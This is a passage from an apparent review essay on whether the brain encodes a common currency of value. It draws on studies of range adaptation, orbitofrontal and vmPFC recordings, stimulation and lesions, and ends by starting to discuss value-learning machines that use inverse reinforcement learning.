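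Menu invariance and range adaptation can both hold because a neuron's response to an offer can be independent of the alternative on that trial and still depend on the range of amounts offered in the session. Suppose a session offers up to 6 drops of B, sometimes against A and sometimes against C. A neuron that encodes the value of B responds equally to 3 drops in either case, because 3 drops are half the maximum. If the next session offers up to 12 drops of B, 3 drops are only a quarter of the maximum and the response halves.

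### Rescaling that leaves choices alone

In *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions*, Rustichini, Conen and colleagues (2017) point out that range adaptation should distort choices. Each of these neurons tracks the value of one juice and adapts only to that juice's range. If a session offers up to 2 drops of A and up to 5 of B, then 1 drop of A and 2.5 drops of B each produce half the maximum response. If the session offers up to 10 drops of B instead, 5 drops of B are needed to produce the same response as 1 drop of A. An animal that compared these firing rates directly would change its exchange rate from 2.5 to 5 drops of B per drop of A just because larger amounts of B had become available.

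They tested this prediction in 220 sessions with two monkeys. Halfway through each session, they halved or doubled the range of amounts offered for one of the juices. If the monkeys chose by comparing raw firing rates, the exchange rate between the juices should have changed by a factor of two. Instead, the ratio of the exchange rates in the two halves averaged 1.006, so the rate stayed about the same.

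Rustichini and colleagues infer that the brain corrects for the adaptation at a later stage. They propose that the connections from each group of neurons grow stronger in proportion to its value range. In the example with up to 2 drops of A and up to 10 of B, suppose the monkey values one drop of A as much as 2.5 drops of B. The range of A is then worth 5 drops of B and the range of B is worth 10, so the connections have strengths of 5 and 10. One drop of A is half of its range and contributes 5 × 0.5, while 2.5 drops of B are a quarter of their range and contribute 10 × 0.25, so both contribute 2.5. Nobody has yet observed the connections changing in this way, and the behaviour is also compatible with choices that don't depend on these neurons at all.

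Even if the proposal is right, the OFC neurons in this example do not meet Levy and Glimcher's condition. The monkey finds 1 drop of A and 2.5 drops of B equally desirable, but one offer produces half the maximum firing rate and the other a quarter. The two juices would be on a common scale only after the connections had reweighted the signals. An experimenter who recorded only from the OFC could therefore conclude that the animal had no common currency, even though it had one downstream.

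Rescaling a signal and later undoing the rescaling protects it from noise, much as a sound engineer might boost a quiet recording before sending it down a noisy line. Rustichini and colleagues prove that, when firing rises linearly with value, an animal gains the most on average if its neurons use their full firing range in every context. Their theory also predicts that choices become less precise as the range of values widens. Choices were more variable in sessions with wider ranges, though the correlation between the range and the sharpness of choice was moderate in one monkey (−0.41 over 73 sessions) and weak in the other (−0.26 over 91).

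The benefit could be large. The monkeys took the less valuable option on 8.7 percent of trials, and so lost about 5 percent of the value that perfect choices would have gained over random ones. In a simulation, making choices half as sharp raised the loss to 15 percent, and making them a tenth as sharp raised it to 55 percent. Rustichini and colleagues add that if the correction lagged behind the adaptation, preferences would shift temporarily whenever the range changed. They suggest this might explain some effects of framing and anchoring, in which the wording of a question or an irrelevant number influences people's choices.

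### The same adaptation in brain scans

In *BOLD Subjective Value Signals Exhibit Robust Range Adaptation*, Cox and Kable (2014) looked for range adaptation in people choosing between a fixed payment now and various payments later. The values of the later payments covered a narrow range in one condition and a wide range in the other. Activity followed value in the vmPFC, the ventral striatum, and the posterior and anterior cingulate cortex.

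If the scale were fixed, the slope would be the same in both conditions, and activity would span a wider range when the values did. Cox and Kable found no region where activity spanned a reliably wider range. The slope was steeper in the narrow condition throughout the network, but the difference was significant only in the posterior cingulate and the ventral striatum. The evidence against a fixed scale is weaker in the vmPFC, the region that matters most to the common-currency hypothesis.

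If a person's slope depends on the range, researchers can't compare slopes between people or experiments without knowing what was on offer. The exchange-rate test has a related problem, because it could succeed by accident. For example, someone might value a chocolate at $2 in an experiment that offers up to four chocolates or up to $8. The largest offer of each kind is then worth $8 to this person. Even if the brain rescaled chocolate and money separately, the slope per chocolate would be twice the slope per dollar, which is the correct exchange rate.

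Raising the largest sum to $16 would show whether chocolate and money have separate scales. If they do, the slope per dollar would halve while the slope per chocolate stayed the same. The ratio of the slopes would then put a chocolate at $4, though the person would still trade it for $2. If chocolate and money shared one range, both slopes would fall by the same proportion and the ratio would stay at two. Cox and Kable used only money, so their experiment doesn't show which happens.

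Smith and colleagues' experiment on faces and money suggests that the two rewards at least partly shared a range. Towards the back of the vmPFC, the balance between the responses to the two rewards was related to how people traded faces for money. If the brain had rescaled the rewards completely separately, the most attractive face would have produced the maximum response in everyone, however much they would pay to see it, and this relationship would not have appeared.

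### Single items and bundles

*Is the whole the sum of its parts?*, by Logan Cross, Ryan Webb and John O'Doherty, tested whether the scale changes from one trial to the next. It appeared as a preprint in May 2025 and does not seem to have been published in a journal since. Fourteen people each completed more than 900 trials in the scanner over three days, far more than in a typical study. On each trial they chose between a sum of money and either a single item or a bundle of two. Single items and bundles came in random order, so participants could not slowly adapt to one kind of trial.

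In the bids that participants made beforehand, bundles were usually worth less than the sum of their parts. The fitted equation was:

bid for bundle = $0.83 + 0.73 × (bid for first item) + 0.73 × (bid for second item)

The fitted equation predicts a bid of $6.67 for two items worth $4 each. Carelessness could explain some of the shortfall in the slopes, because random errors in the item bids flatten a fitted line and raise its starting point. For two $1 items, the equation predicts a bid of $2.29, more than their combined value. Random errors affect averages less, and the averages also show a discount. The average bid for a food bundle was $5.96, or 11 percent less than twice the average bid for a single food. The discount was 25 percent for bundles of two trinkets and 19 percent for a food with a trinket.

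The slopes were lower, at 0.61, for two copies of the same item, as expected if a second mug is less useful than the first. Curved equations fitted the bids better than the straight line, and the best was based on divisive normalization, in which each item reduces the other's contribution.

Cross and colleagues then tested whether a decoder trained on brain activity for single items could predict the value of bundles, and vice versa. It worked in both directions in several areas towards the top and side of the prefrontal cortex, including the dmPFC. In the vmPFC and OFC, a decoder trained on single items could predict the value of bundles, but one trained on bundles could not reliably predict the value of single items. No region had a code that worked only for single items or only for bundles.

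As with snacks and money, successful decoding does not mean that items and bundles shared a scale, because Cross and colleagues had first converted each bid into the number of standard deviations it fell from the average for that kind of trial. This removed any difference in scale between the two sets of bids.

To test whether the scale changes, Cross and colleagues compared vmPFC activity with bids in dollars and with bids converted to standard deviations from the average for single items or bundles. Based on the group averages for food, a $6 bid was 0.8 standard deviations above average for a single item but almost exactly average for a bundle. A signal that followed dollars would be equally strong for both, while a rescaled signal would be stronger for the single item. They report that converted bids explained vmPFC activity better than dollars did, and better than the difference between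 the bid and the money on offer.

That comparison is weak because the size of a slope depends on its units. If activity rises by 0.1 units per dollar and the standard deviation is $4, it rises by 0.4 units per standard deviation. The second slope is larger even when activity follows dollars perfectly. Cross and colleagues do not describe converting the two slopes to the same unit, so the larger slope for converted bids is not good evidence of rescaling.

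A second analysis avoids this problem. It measured how much the pattern of activity differed between each pair of trials and compared several models of those differences. In the vmPFC, the medial OFC and the dmPFC, the best model allowed value to have a weaker effect on bundle trials than on item trials, and the fitted effect was weaker for bundles. Cross and colleagues report p < 0.001 for this difference, but their test statistic (t = −3.36) would correspond to about 0.005 across 14 people.

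A fixed but curved scale could also make the effect of value look weaker for bundles. If activity follows the square root of value, it rises by one unit between $1 and $4 and by one more between $4 and $9. Bundles tend to be worth more than single items, so they would lie on the flatter part of the curve. Divisive normalization also produces a fixed curve when one adds up the activity for both items in a bundle. With σ at $8, two $4 items produce a total of 8/16, or 0.5 of the maximum, and so does a single $8 item. The winning model allowed both a curve and a separate scale for bundles, but none of its competitors had the curve alone. The study therefore gives good evidence that activity is not proportional to dollars, but weaker evidence that the scale switches between items and bundles.

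### Do two small rewards look like one large one?

Hayden and Niv proposed a demanding test of whether neurons encode value. In an experiment by Erin Rich and Joni Wallis, a decoder could identify from OFC activity which of four amounts of juice a monkey had been offered. Hayden and Niv object that the neurons might have represented the four offers as four different things, without representing any as larger than another. They suggest presenting two offers of 0.05 ml together, in a combination the animal has never seen. If the neurons encode value, their activity should resemble the response to a single offer of 0.10 ml. As far as Hayden and Niv knew in 2021, nobody had run this test.

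The bundle study provides partial evidence. Each bundle appeared in the scanner only once a day, so participants had little chance to learn it as a separate item, and a decoder trained on single items could still predict its value. But the bundles were made up of items the decoder had trained on. If a region responded only to which items were present, the pattern for tea and a mug might be roughly the tea pattern plus the mug pattern. A decoder trained to predict $3 for the tea and $4 for the mug would then predict about $7 for the pair, even though the region contained no signal for value. Training the decoder on some items and testing it on bundles of others would rule this out.

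The test also needs adjusting because a bundle can be worth less than the sum of its items. Participants would bid about $5.20, not $6, for two items worth $3 each, so a value signal for the pair should match the signal for a single item worth $5.20. If Cross and colleagues are right that the vmPFC rescales items and bundles separately, the two signals would not match, and the vmPFC would fail the test. However, their participants always chose between goods and money, never between an item and a bundle, where a mismatch would cause problems.

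Results are more favourable when all the options are bundles. *Single-Dimensional Human Brain Signals for Two-Dimensional Economic Choice Options* reports a scanning experiment in which people chose between bundles of two rewards in different amounts. Bundles that a person found equally desirable produced similar activity in the striatum, the midbrain and the medial OFC, even when they contained different amounts of each reward. Activity changed steadily as the bundles became more desirable. This is close to Levy and Glimcher's condition, although the experiment may have missed small differences in activity. The results also don't show whether a bundle and an equally desirable single item would produce the same activity.

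### A movable scale or a code for preference

Defenders of the common-currency hypothesis can treat these results as evidence of a scale whose unit changes with the context. Hayden and Niv think a simpler explanation is that the neurons encode relative preference. In their view, a signal that depends on the alternatives is the result of a comparison, so it can't also be the value that went into the comparison. They cite experiments that presented two options one after the other, in which activity in several value regions tracked the value of the first option until the second appeared, then tracked the difference between their values.

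The movable scale better explains the neurons that follow the value of an offered juice. A signal for preference should change when B goes from the better juice to the worse one, but these neurons' responses typically did not. Hayden and Niv acknowledge this result but say that most findings show a dependence on the alternatives. Two of the findings they cite, including Padoa-Schioppa's in 2009, concern the range or spread of rewards in a session, not the alternative on a particular trial. Neurons that adapt to a range still signal how much better one offer is than another, which a preference alone would not show.

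The human evidence is harder to interpret. In the bundle study, people chose between the goods and a sum of money equal to their median bid for that type of trial, item or bundle. If someone's median was $3 for items and $5 for bundles, they would easily choose a $5 item over the money but be indifferent between the money and a $5 bundle. Brain activity that reflected how strongly they preferred the goods to the money would therefore look very much like value rescaled within each condition. Offering the same sum against items and bundles would help to separate the two explanations.

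These readings differ in whether researchers could recover an option's value from the signal. If the scale moves, they can convert activity back into value as long as they know the range. In the first example, 0.25 of the maximum means $4 if the range is $16, but without knowing the range, no one could tell whether it meant $4 or $2. If the signal encodes only relative preference, knowing the range would not help, because the signal does not contain the amount.

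Accepting a movable scale also weakens the hypothesis, because Levy and Glimcher's condition would then apply only within a single context. Zheng and colleagues describe behavioural research as moving similarly towards the view that people construct value in context. But if defenders can decide after an experiment what counted as a context, they can explain away any mismatch. Cross and colleagues' results suggest that even items and bundles that alternate at random within one session may not share a context. To keep the hypothesis testable, its defenders have to specify in advance which offers share a scale.

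## Recordings from neurons, brain damage and stimulation

Brain scans can't show whether any single neuron places two goods on one scale, but an electrode that records one cell at a time can. In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded 931 neurons in the OFC of monkeys choosing between juices. Harvard Gazette's *Attention shoppers researchers find neurons that encode the value of different goods* (2006) describes a population of neurons that assigns values to different goods "on a common value scale".

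### Choosing between juices

The monkeys chose between two juices in amounts that varied from trial to trial. If a monkey chooses one drop of juice A over one or two drops of B, chooses four drops of B over one of A, and splits its choices evenly between one drop of A and three of B, then a drop of A is worth three drops of B to that monkey. The experimenter can then express every offer in drops of B. For example, two drops of A are worth six drops of B.

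Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found three main kinds of cell. Offer value cells followed the worth of one particular juice, whether or not the monkey took it. Chosen value cells followed the worth of whichever juice the monkey took, and chosen juice cells signalled only which juice that was. For the imaginary monkey, the cells would follow these quantities:

| Offer | Monkey takes | Offer value of A | Offer value of B | Chosen value | Chosen juice |
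|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 drop of A or 2 of B | A | 3 | 2 | 3 | A |
| 1 drop of A or 6 of B | B | 3 | 6 | 6 | B |
| 2 drops of A or 3 of B | A | 6 | 3 | 6 | A |

Offer value and chosen value responses were about equally common in Padoa-Schioppa's 2009 analysis of range adaptation. The signals did not depend on which side of the screen a juice appeared or which movement the monkey made to choose it, so they were not movement plans.

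The chosen value cells come closest to meeting Levy and Glimcher's condition that equally desirable offers produce equal activity. In the last two rows of the table, such a cell fires equally for six drops of B and two drops of A. But its activity reflects the worth of the option the monkey takes, so it seems to result from the decision. The offer value cells could supply the values that the decision compares, but each responds to only one juice. Within a session, the worth of an offer of B may be little more than the number of drops multiplied by a constant, in which case a cell that registered the amount of B would look the same as one that registered its worth.

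In *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex*, Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2021) changed how much monkeys valued different juices, while keeping the amounts the same, by letting them drink. The monkeys tired of some juices faster than others, and their choices shifted accordingly. OFC responses fell with the value of each juice, which would not happen if the cells registered only amount.

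The three kinds of cell might also be convenient labels for a continuous mixture. To check this, Onken, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex*, developed a test that sorts neurons into clusters twice, once without reference to any variable and once by the variables they seem to encode, and then measures how well the two sortings agree. They concluded that the OFC cells do form distinct groups.

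Similar groups of cells also appear in artificial networks. Battista, Padoa-Schioppa and Wang (2026), in *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, trained 20 networks of simulated excitatory and inhibitory neurons to choose between goods, using only reward as feedback. All 20 developed offer value, chosen value and choice cells. Input connections stored the relative values of the goods, and connections within the networks compared them. When the researchers removed the internal connections, the networks still carried information about value but could no longer choose.

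The simulations make it plausible that a brain would develop these cell types by learning. They are weaker evidence that a brain needs a common scale, because the researchers trained each network on a reward that was already a single number, with the true exchange rate between the goods built in.

### One value or separate parts

Most options have several parts, such as a prize and the odds of winning it. A neuron that carries an option's overall value should respond equally to any two combinations that the animal likes equally. Wolfram Schultz's *Orbitofrontal cortex neurons* describes an OFC neuron that passed this test when monkeys chose between bundles of two rewards. It responded similarly to equally preferred bundles that held different amounts of juice. It responded more strongly to a preferred bundle, even when the other bundle contained more of one reward.

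Simone Ferrari-Toniolo and Wolfram Schultz (2023) varied the size and probability of rewards and found that individual OFC neurons responded to them in very different ways. Single cells did not reliably reflect the monkey's preferences, but a code that combined the whole population closely matched its subjective values. This shows that the population contains information about a common value, but not that the rest of the brain extracts it.

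In *Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom*, Grabenhorst, Schultz and Ferrari-Toniolo (2026) applied a test from economic theory to the amygdala, a region deep in the temporal lobe. Suppose someone prefers A to B and B to C. Under the continuity axiom, there is some probability p at which the person is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. If A were infinitely better than B, even a tiny chance of A would beat B, and no such p would exist. The axiom therefore requires that a gain in one part of an option can make up for a loss in another.

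A monkey might be indifferent between a sure 0.4 ml of juice and a 50 percent chance of 0.6 ml. A neuron that carries the monkey's subjective value should then fire equally for these two options. If it instead fires equally for them when the chance of winning is 67 percent, where the average payoffs are equal, it is tracking the objective amount of juice rather than its value to the monkey.

Grabenhorst and colleagues recorded 233 amygdala neurons while monkeys chose between gambles, and 28 responded to both the size and the probability of the first offer. In 16 of these, the neuron's indifference points rose and fell with the monkey's as the offers changed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average difference between the two sets of points was only 0.008, but the standard deviation was 0.29. The neurons' indifference points therefore matched the monkeys' on average, but a single estimate could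 easily put an indifference point of 0.5 at 0.2 or 0.8. Some of that scatter must be noise, since each neuron was typically recorded for only 150 trials.

Researchers have also found value signals in people with epilepsy, using electrodes that surgeons implant to locate the source of seizures. Alizée Lopez-Persem and colleagues (2020) recorded from 36 such patients as they rated how much they liked various items. High-frequency activity rose with the ratings in the vmPFC, the lateral OFC and other regions, including the hippocampus. The researchers could decode value for several categories of item, even during a task that distracted patients from how much they liked the items. The signals also had a component that was strongest at both ends of the rating scale. The researchers interpreted this component as confidence, as Lebreton and colleagues had done with a similar one in brain scans.

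In *Electrophysiological population dynamics reveal context dependencies during decision making*, epilepsy patients reported in an auction how much snacks were worth to them. Activity rose with value at many sites in the OFC and elsewhere, and at other OFC sites it also depended on what the patients had seen before. Both studies confirm that the value signals in brain scans correspond to electrical activity. Patients in these studies didn't trade one category for another, so the results don't test for a common scale. But they suggest that value signals are far more widespread than a hypothesis about one small area would predict.

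### Comparing like with like

Perkins and Rich (2025), in *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*, offer the most direct evidence against overall values in the OFC. Two monkeys chose between drinks that differed in sweetness and in the probability of delivery. A separate bar on the screen represented each attribute, so an eye tracker could record which attribute the monkey was looking at. A taller bar meant a better attribute for some bar colours and a worse one for others.

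The colours helped to reveal how the monkeys chose. If a monkey compares sweetness with sweetness, it should make more mistakes when a taller bar means a sweeter drink for one option but a less sweet drink for the other. If it first combines each drink's sweetness and probability, it should make more mistakes when the bars for those two attributes follow different rules. Perkins and Rich found that accuracy fell only when the bars for the same attribute followed different rules. The monkeys also shifted their gaze between the same attribute of the two drinks more often than between the two attributes of one drink.

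Perkins and Rich recorded 322 neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) as monkeys chose between two drinks. A neuron that carried a drink's overall value would respond in the same direction to both of the drink's attributes. At any one time, only about 10 percent of the neurons did so for the chosen drink, and almost none did for the rejected one. Between 20 and 30 percent responded to just one attribute. About 200 milliseconds after the monkey looked at a bar representing one attribute, firing tended to rise with the value of that attribute and fall with the value of the matching attribute of the other drink.

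This suggests that these neurons compare attributes. Perkins and Rich found that the monkeys' choices fitted a weighted sum of sweetness and probability. As with pay and effort, comparing one attribute at a time leads to the same choice as valuing each drink as a whole, and both methods need an exchange rate that sets how much sweetness makes up for a lower probability.

The result is strong evidence that most OFC neurons did not encode a value for each drink in this task, but the monkey's brain must still have weighed one attribute against the other somewhere.

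The display gave each attribute its own bar, which may also have encouraged attribute-by-attribute comparison. In *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making*, Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues (2019) used a single picture to represent each value, so the monkeys had no separate attributes to compare. When the second picture appeared, many OFC neurons signalled the difference in value between the two.

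Ferro, Cash-Padgett and colleagues (2024), in *Gaze-centered gating, reactivation, and reevaluation of economic value in orbitofrontal cortex*, showed monkeys two gambles one after the other, with a blank screen after each. During the blanks, the monkeys often looked at the empty place where a gamble had been, and the longer they looked, the more likely they were to choose that gamble. During these looks, the activity of OFC neurons followed the value of the gamble that had been there, even if the monkey had seen the other gamble more recently.

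Defenders of a common currency can accept this, because a single set of neurons could value each option in turn on the same scale. But a recording from those neurons would show only the value of the option the animal was considering at that moment, so researchers would also need to know which option that was.

### Values along a curve

Researchers often look for value neurons by testing whether firing rises or falls in a straight line with value, but many neurons do neither. Grabenhorst and colleagues recorded 156 amygdala neurons during a task without choices. Of these, 26 fired more only for larger rewards, and 13 fired less for larger rewards. In a brain scan, these opposite responses would partly cancel out.

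Jurewicz, Sleezer and colleagues (2024), in *Irrational choices via a curvilinear representational geometry for value*, looked for neurons whose firing varied with value in any way. Two monkeys uncovered offers of juice one at a time, and could accept each offer, move on to another or go back. Firing was related to value in 46 of 122 vmPFC neurons, and in 19 of those 46 a curve fit the relationship better than a straight line. Such a neuron might respond most strongly to a medium-sized reward. Average firing across all the neurons still rose steadily with value, so a scan of the same region could appear to support a simple linear scale.

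The activity of the whole population can be represented as a point in a space with one dimension for each neuron. Jurewicz and colleagues found that this point moved along a curve as value rose, rather than along the straight line expected of a linear scale. When they trained a linear decoder on the upper half of the values, its predictions for the lower half were essentially uncorrelated with the true values (r = −0.01). A decoder trained on the lower half did no better at predicting the upper half.

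A curve can lead to bad choices if the next stage of the brain reads it as a straight line. Suppose that rewards worth 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 lie evenly spaced around a semicircle with a radius of 10, and that the brain reads values along the straight line from the worst offer to the best. If the offers are worth 4, 3 and 2, the best two are 7.1 units apart on that line. If the worst offer is worth 0 instead of 2, the line runs in a different direction and the best two are only 2.9 units apart. With the same amount of noise, the brain would confuse the best two more often, even though nobody would want the worst offer in either case.

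The monkeys' errors fit this prediction. They chose the best offer they had seen about 95 percent of the time but made more mistakes when the worst offer was especially poor. This held after Jurewicz and colleagues accounted for the value of the best offer and its lead over the second best. Divisive normalization predicts fewer mistakes in that case, because a poor offer adds less to the sum by which the brain divides, leaving the other signals stronger and easier to tell apart.

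It's less certain that the curve caused the errors. Jurewicz and colleagues hadn't designed the task to test for these errors, and they recorded most of the neurons at different times and combined the recordings afterwards. A curve can still serve as a common scale if the brain can work out positions along it and different rewards share the same curve. The experiment can't show whether different rewards share a curve, because every offer was an amount of juice.

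### The ventral striatum between value and action

Brain scans had shown strong value signals in the ventral striatum but no clear evidence of a common scale. In *Signatures of Value Comparison in Ventral Striatum Neurons*, Strait, Sleezer and Hayden (2015) recorded 124 neurons in this region while monkeys chose between gambles for water. They compared these with 156 vmPFC neurons from an earlier experiment that used the same task.

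A neuron that follows the overall value of a gamble should change its firing in the same direction when the prize grows as when the odds improve. Across neurons, sensitivity to the prize had a correlation with sensitivity to the odds of 0.24 in the ventral striatum and 0.25 in the vmPFC. Strait and colleagues take this as evidence of a single value scale in both regions. The correlations are reliable but small, so many of the neurons could still follow only the prize or only the odds, as Perkins and Rich found in the OFC.

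The neurons also seemed to take part in comparing the gambles. Once the second gamble appeared, neurons that fired more for a better first gamble tended to fire less for a better second one. Firing in the ventral striatum began to predict the monkey's choice 180 milliseconds after the second gamble appeared, and firing in the vmPFC began to predict it after 440 milliseconds. This order does not fit easily with a simple account in which the cortex decides and the striatum carries out the decision, but Strait and colleagues caution that either region might receive a copy of a choice made elsewhere.

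In *Role of the primate ventral striatum as a neural hub*, Nejime, Yun and colleagues (2026) examined the change from value to choice more closely. Monkeys saw one of six pictures, each worth a fixed amount of liquid between 0.12 and 0.42 ml. They could release a button to take that amount, or keep holding the button to get whatever the next picture was worth. At some point, 42 of 125 neurons mainly tracked the value of the first picture, 56 mainly tracked the choice and 81 were in between. The groups overlap because some neurons changed as the decision progressed. On average, the value signals came first and the choice signals last.

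The choice signals were not merely commands to move the hand. When the monkeys had no decision to make and only had to release the button on cue, just 7 of the 56 choice neurons responded significantly. The value signals also depended on whether the reward was still available. If a monkey had already taken the first picture, the second one barely affected the neurons, even though it would have been worth just as much if the monkey could still choose it.

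These neurons therefore look more like part of the process of choosing an action than a store of values. They could still use a common currency during that process, because a decision requires only the values of the available options. Neither experiment can show whether they do, since Strait and colleagues offered only water and Nejime and colleagues offered a single liquid. Testing this would require recording the same neurons while monkeys chose between rewards as different as juice and the sight of another monkey.

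In *Separate Populations of Neurons in Ventral Striatum Encode Value and Motivation*, Bissonette, Burton and colleagues (2013) varied the size of rats' reward separately from the threat of punishment for a mistake. Both can make an animal try harder, but only a larger reward makes the prospect better. Some neurons tracked value and others tracked motivation, which could explain why scans of the human ventral striatum find signals related to both value and salience.

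Ottenheimer, Richard and Janak (2018), in *Ventral pallidum encodes relative reward value earlier and more robustly*, compared the nucleus accumbens with the ventral pallidum, which receives much of the accumbens's output. When rats received two tasty rewards, one of which they preferred, the ventral pallidum signalled the difference sooner and more strongly than the accumbens did. If the accumbens computed the value and passed it on, its signal should have come first.

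### Changing the signal with electric current

None of these recordings can show that a value signal causes a choice, since the brain might make the decision elsewhere. Sébastien Ballesta and colleagues (2020) therefore passed current through electrodes in the OFC while monkeys chose between juices. The monkeys chose by glancing at the drink they wanted (Neuroscience News, *New Insight Into How Brain Neurons Influence Choices*).

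Offer value cells for the two juices lie side by side, so the current excites both, but it can still favour one juice because of range adaptation. Suppose that juice A is worth between 0 and 10 in a session and juice B between 0 and 4, and that the cells for each juice use their full firing range. If the current adds a tenth of that range to every cell, an offer of A should seem worth 1 more and an offer of B only 0.4 more, so the monkey should choose A more often. If the ranges were the other way round, the same current should favour B.

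Low currents shifted choices towards the juice with the larger range, as one would expect if extra firing signalled extra value to the rest of the brain. This result shows that OFC activity influences choice, and it is some of the best evidence for value signals of any kind. Distraction or a push towards one side of the screen would not explain why the favoured juice depends on the range. High currents disrupted both the valuing and the comparing of the juices, which made choices more erratic.

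*Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* reports that weak stimulation can also disrupt the comparison without changing the values. Experimenters can tell these effects apart by how often the monkey chooses each juice. If stimulation makes juice A more valuable, the monkey might become indifferent between one drop of A and four drops of B instead of three. If stimulation only interferes with the comparison, one drop of A is still worth three of B, but the monkey more often picks the less valuable option when offered one drop of A against two or four of B.

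Such experiments offer a choice between two juices, so they don't show whether the same cells would affect a choice between juice and something other than a drink. Current also spreads to any cell or fibre near the electrode, so the experiments establish the contribution of the OFC as a whole to choice more firmly than the role of any one type of cell.

Stimulating the ventral striatum had a less orderly effect. Nejime and colleagues tested 56 sites and found that current changed choices mainly when the first picture was worth 0.30 ml, an amount the monkeys sometimes took and sometimes refused. At some sites it made them more likely to take the liquid and at others less likely, so the average effect was close to zero. Stimulating the dopamine fibres that reach the region also altered choices. The ventral striatum clearly influences decisions, but these results don't show whether the current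 changed the picture's value or the tendency to release the button, because an increase in either would produce the same behaviour.

### Silencing the orbitofrontal cortex in rodents

If the OFC supplies the values for a choice, silencing it should disrupt choosing. Matthew Gardner and colleagues (2017) tested this in rats choosing between different amounts of two foods, in a task modelled on the juice experiments. They silenced the lateral OFC with optogenetics, which uses light to control genetically modified neurons. The rats went on choosing as before, with the same exchange rate between the foods.

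Silencing the orbitofrontal cortex did impair rats in a different test, which shows that the silencing worked. Rats normally lose interest in a signal for food after the food has become unappealing, for instance because it made them ill, but rats with the region silenced did not. The orbitofrontal cortex therefore seems to help an animal work out the consequences of a change in circumstances, but rats can make familiar trade-offs without it.

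Long training may explain the difference. An animal that has faced the same offers thousands of times could have learned which to choose, and would no longer need to work out what they are worth. In a 2020 follow-up, Gardner and colleagues found that silencing the OFC affected rats' preferences when they first had to choose between a new pair of foods, but not once those preferences were established. Since the case for a common scale is strongest for new choices, this result is more favourable to the hypothesis than the 2017 one.

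Kevin Miller, Matthew Botvinick and Carlos Brody (2022) separated learning from choosing in a single task. A rat first picked one of two ports. Each port usually led to a particular one of two further ports, where the rat received water with a probability that changed over time. The rat chose only at the first step, so it needed the values of the first pair of ports to choose. The values of the second pair mattered for learning, because the rat had to compare what it expected there with what it got.

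OFC neurons carried much more information about the values needed for learning than about those needed for choosing. The effects of silencing the region also fitted a model in which the OFC informs a learning process elsewhere in the brain, but not one in which it drives choices directly. If the same is true of people, a scan could find a value signal in the OFC or vmPFC during a choice that doesn't depend on that signal. Sripada's version of the hypothesis, in which a common currency may operate only during learning, could accommodate this result, but Levy and Glimcher's could not.

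In *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, mice chose between juices in varying amounts, much as the monkeys had. When the researchers silenced the lateral orbital area, the mice's exchange rate between juices changed erratically and their choices became more variable. The researchers also found cells that encoded the value of each offer, the value of the chosen offer and the choice itself. Unlike in monkeys, the activity of these cells depended on where the juice was.

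Differences in training, tasks and exactly which tissue the researchers silenced probably explain the conflict between the rat and mouse results better than a large difference in how the two species choose. It is uncertain how closely any part of a rodent's frontal lobe corresponds to the monkey OFC, let alone to the human vmPFC. The negative results from rats don't contradict the stimulation results from monkeys, because stimulating a region with current can influence a choice even if the region isn't necessary for that choice.

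### People with damage to the vmPFC

Strokes, tumours and burst blood vessels sometimes destroy part of the vmPFC, so researchers can study how people choose without it. Nathalie Camille and colleagues (2011) asked people with such damage to choose between bundles containing different amounts of two goods. They then tested whether the choices satisfied the generalized axiom of revealed preference, as they must if a person is maximizing any single quantity.

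Someone would violate the axiom by choosing one chocolate bar and four cartons of juice over three bars and two cartons, and then choosing the three bars and two cartons over one bar and five cartons. These choices are inconsistent because the person first prefers the bundle with one bar, then rejects it even with an extra carton of juice. People with vmPFC damage violated the axiom more often than other people did, and Camille and colleagues concluded that the region plays a critical role in maximizing value.

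However, a person can also violate the axiom by choosing unreliably. Suppose two people both rank three posters in the order A, B, C. If the first chooses A over B and B over C 80 percent of the time, and A over C 90 percent of the time, their choices will form a circle in about 10 percent of sets of three. If the second person's figures are 95, 95 and 99 percent, circles will appear in only about 1 percent. Both have the same consistent ranking, but the first makes more mistakes.

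Repeating the choices can help distinguish noisy preferences from ones that really run in a circle. If a person's ranking changes from one choice to the next but never runs in a circle, the chance of choosing A over B, plus the chance of choosing B over C, minus the chance of choosing A over C, can't exceed 1. For the noisier person above, the total is 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.9, or 0.7. For a person with circular preferences who chose A over B, B over C and C over A, each 80 percent of the time, the total would be 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.2, or 1.4.

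Linda Yu, Jason Dana and Joseph Kable (2022) gave people with vmPFC damage repeated choices between artworks, between brands of chocolate bar and between gambles. They compared them with healthy people and with people who had damage elsewhere in the frontal lobe. Those with vmPFC damage changed their minds more often, but all of them made choices consistent with transitive preferences. This suggests that the violations in the 2011 study came from unstable preferences rather than circular ones.

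This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the vmPFC holds the brain's only common scale. Without that scale, people should have nothing to keep their choices in order. If they instead chose whichever option was better on more attributes, for instance, some of their preferences should be circular. A noisier ranking would make sense if the vmPFC made values more precise or more stable while other regions also represented them. That is plausible, because the recordings from epilepsy patients found value signals in the hippocampus and at many other sites. Some patients with vmPFC damage may also have kept enough of the region to go on using it.

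Transitive choices don't prove that a common scale survived the damage, because a person who always chooses by a single attribute also chooses transitively. Yu and colleagues' participants chose between two artworks or two chocolate bars, but not between an artwork and a chocolate bar, so the vmPFC could still be necessary for comparing different kinds of things while other parts of the brain rank things of the same kind. The bundles in the 2011 study required people to trade one good for another, but that study can't distinguish a faulty exchange rate from a noisy one.

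## Whether a value learner could read preference from the signal

If future experiments confirm the common-currency hypothesis and show that vmPFC activity places sandwiches, paperbacks and compliments on one scale, that activity would seem an ideal source of data for value learners, which are machines designed to infer what people want. Existing value learners rely mainly on what people do and say. In inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method, the machine infers the rewards that best explain a person's actions. This requires an assumption about how well people pursue what they want, usually that they pick the best option apart from random slips. But people also make systematic mistakes, and a machine that treats those mistakes as preferences learns the wrong goals.

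### What behaviour leaves open

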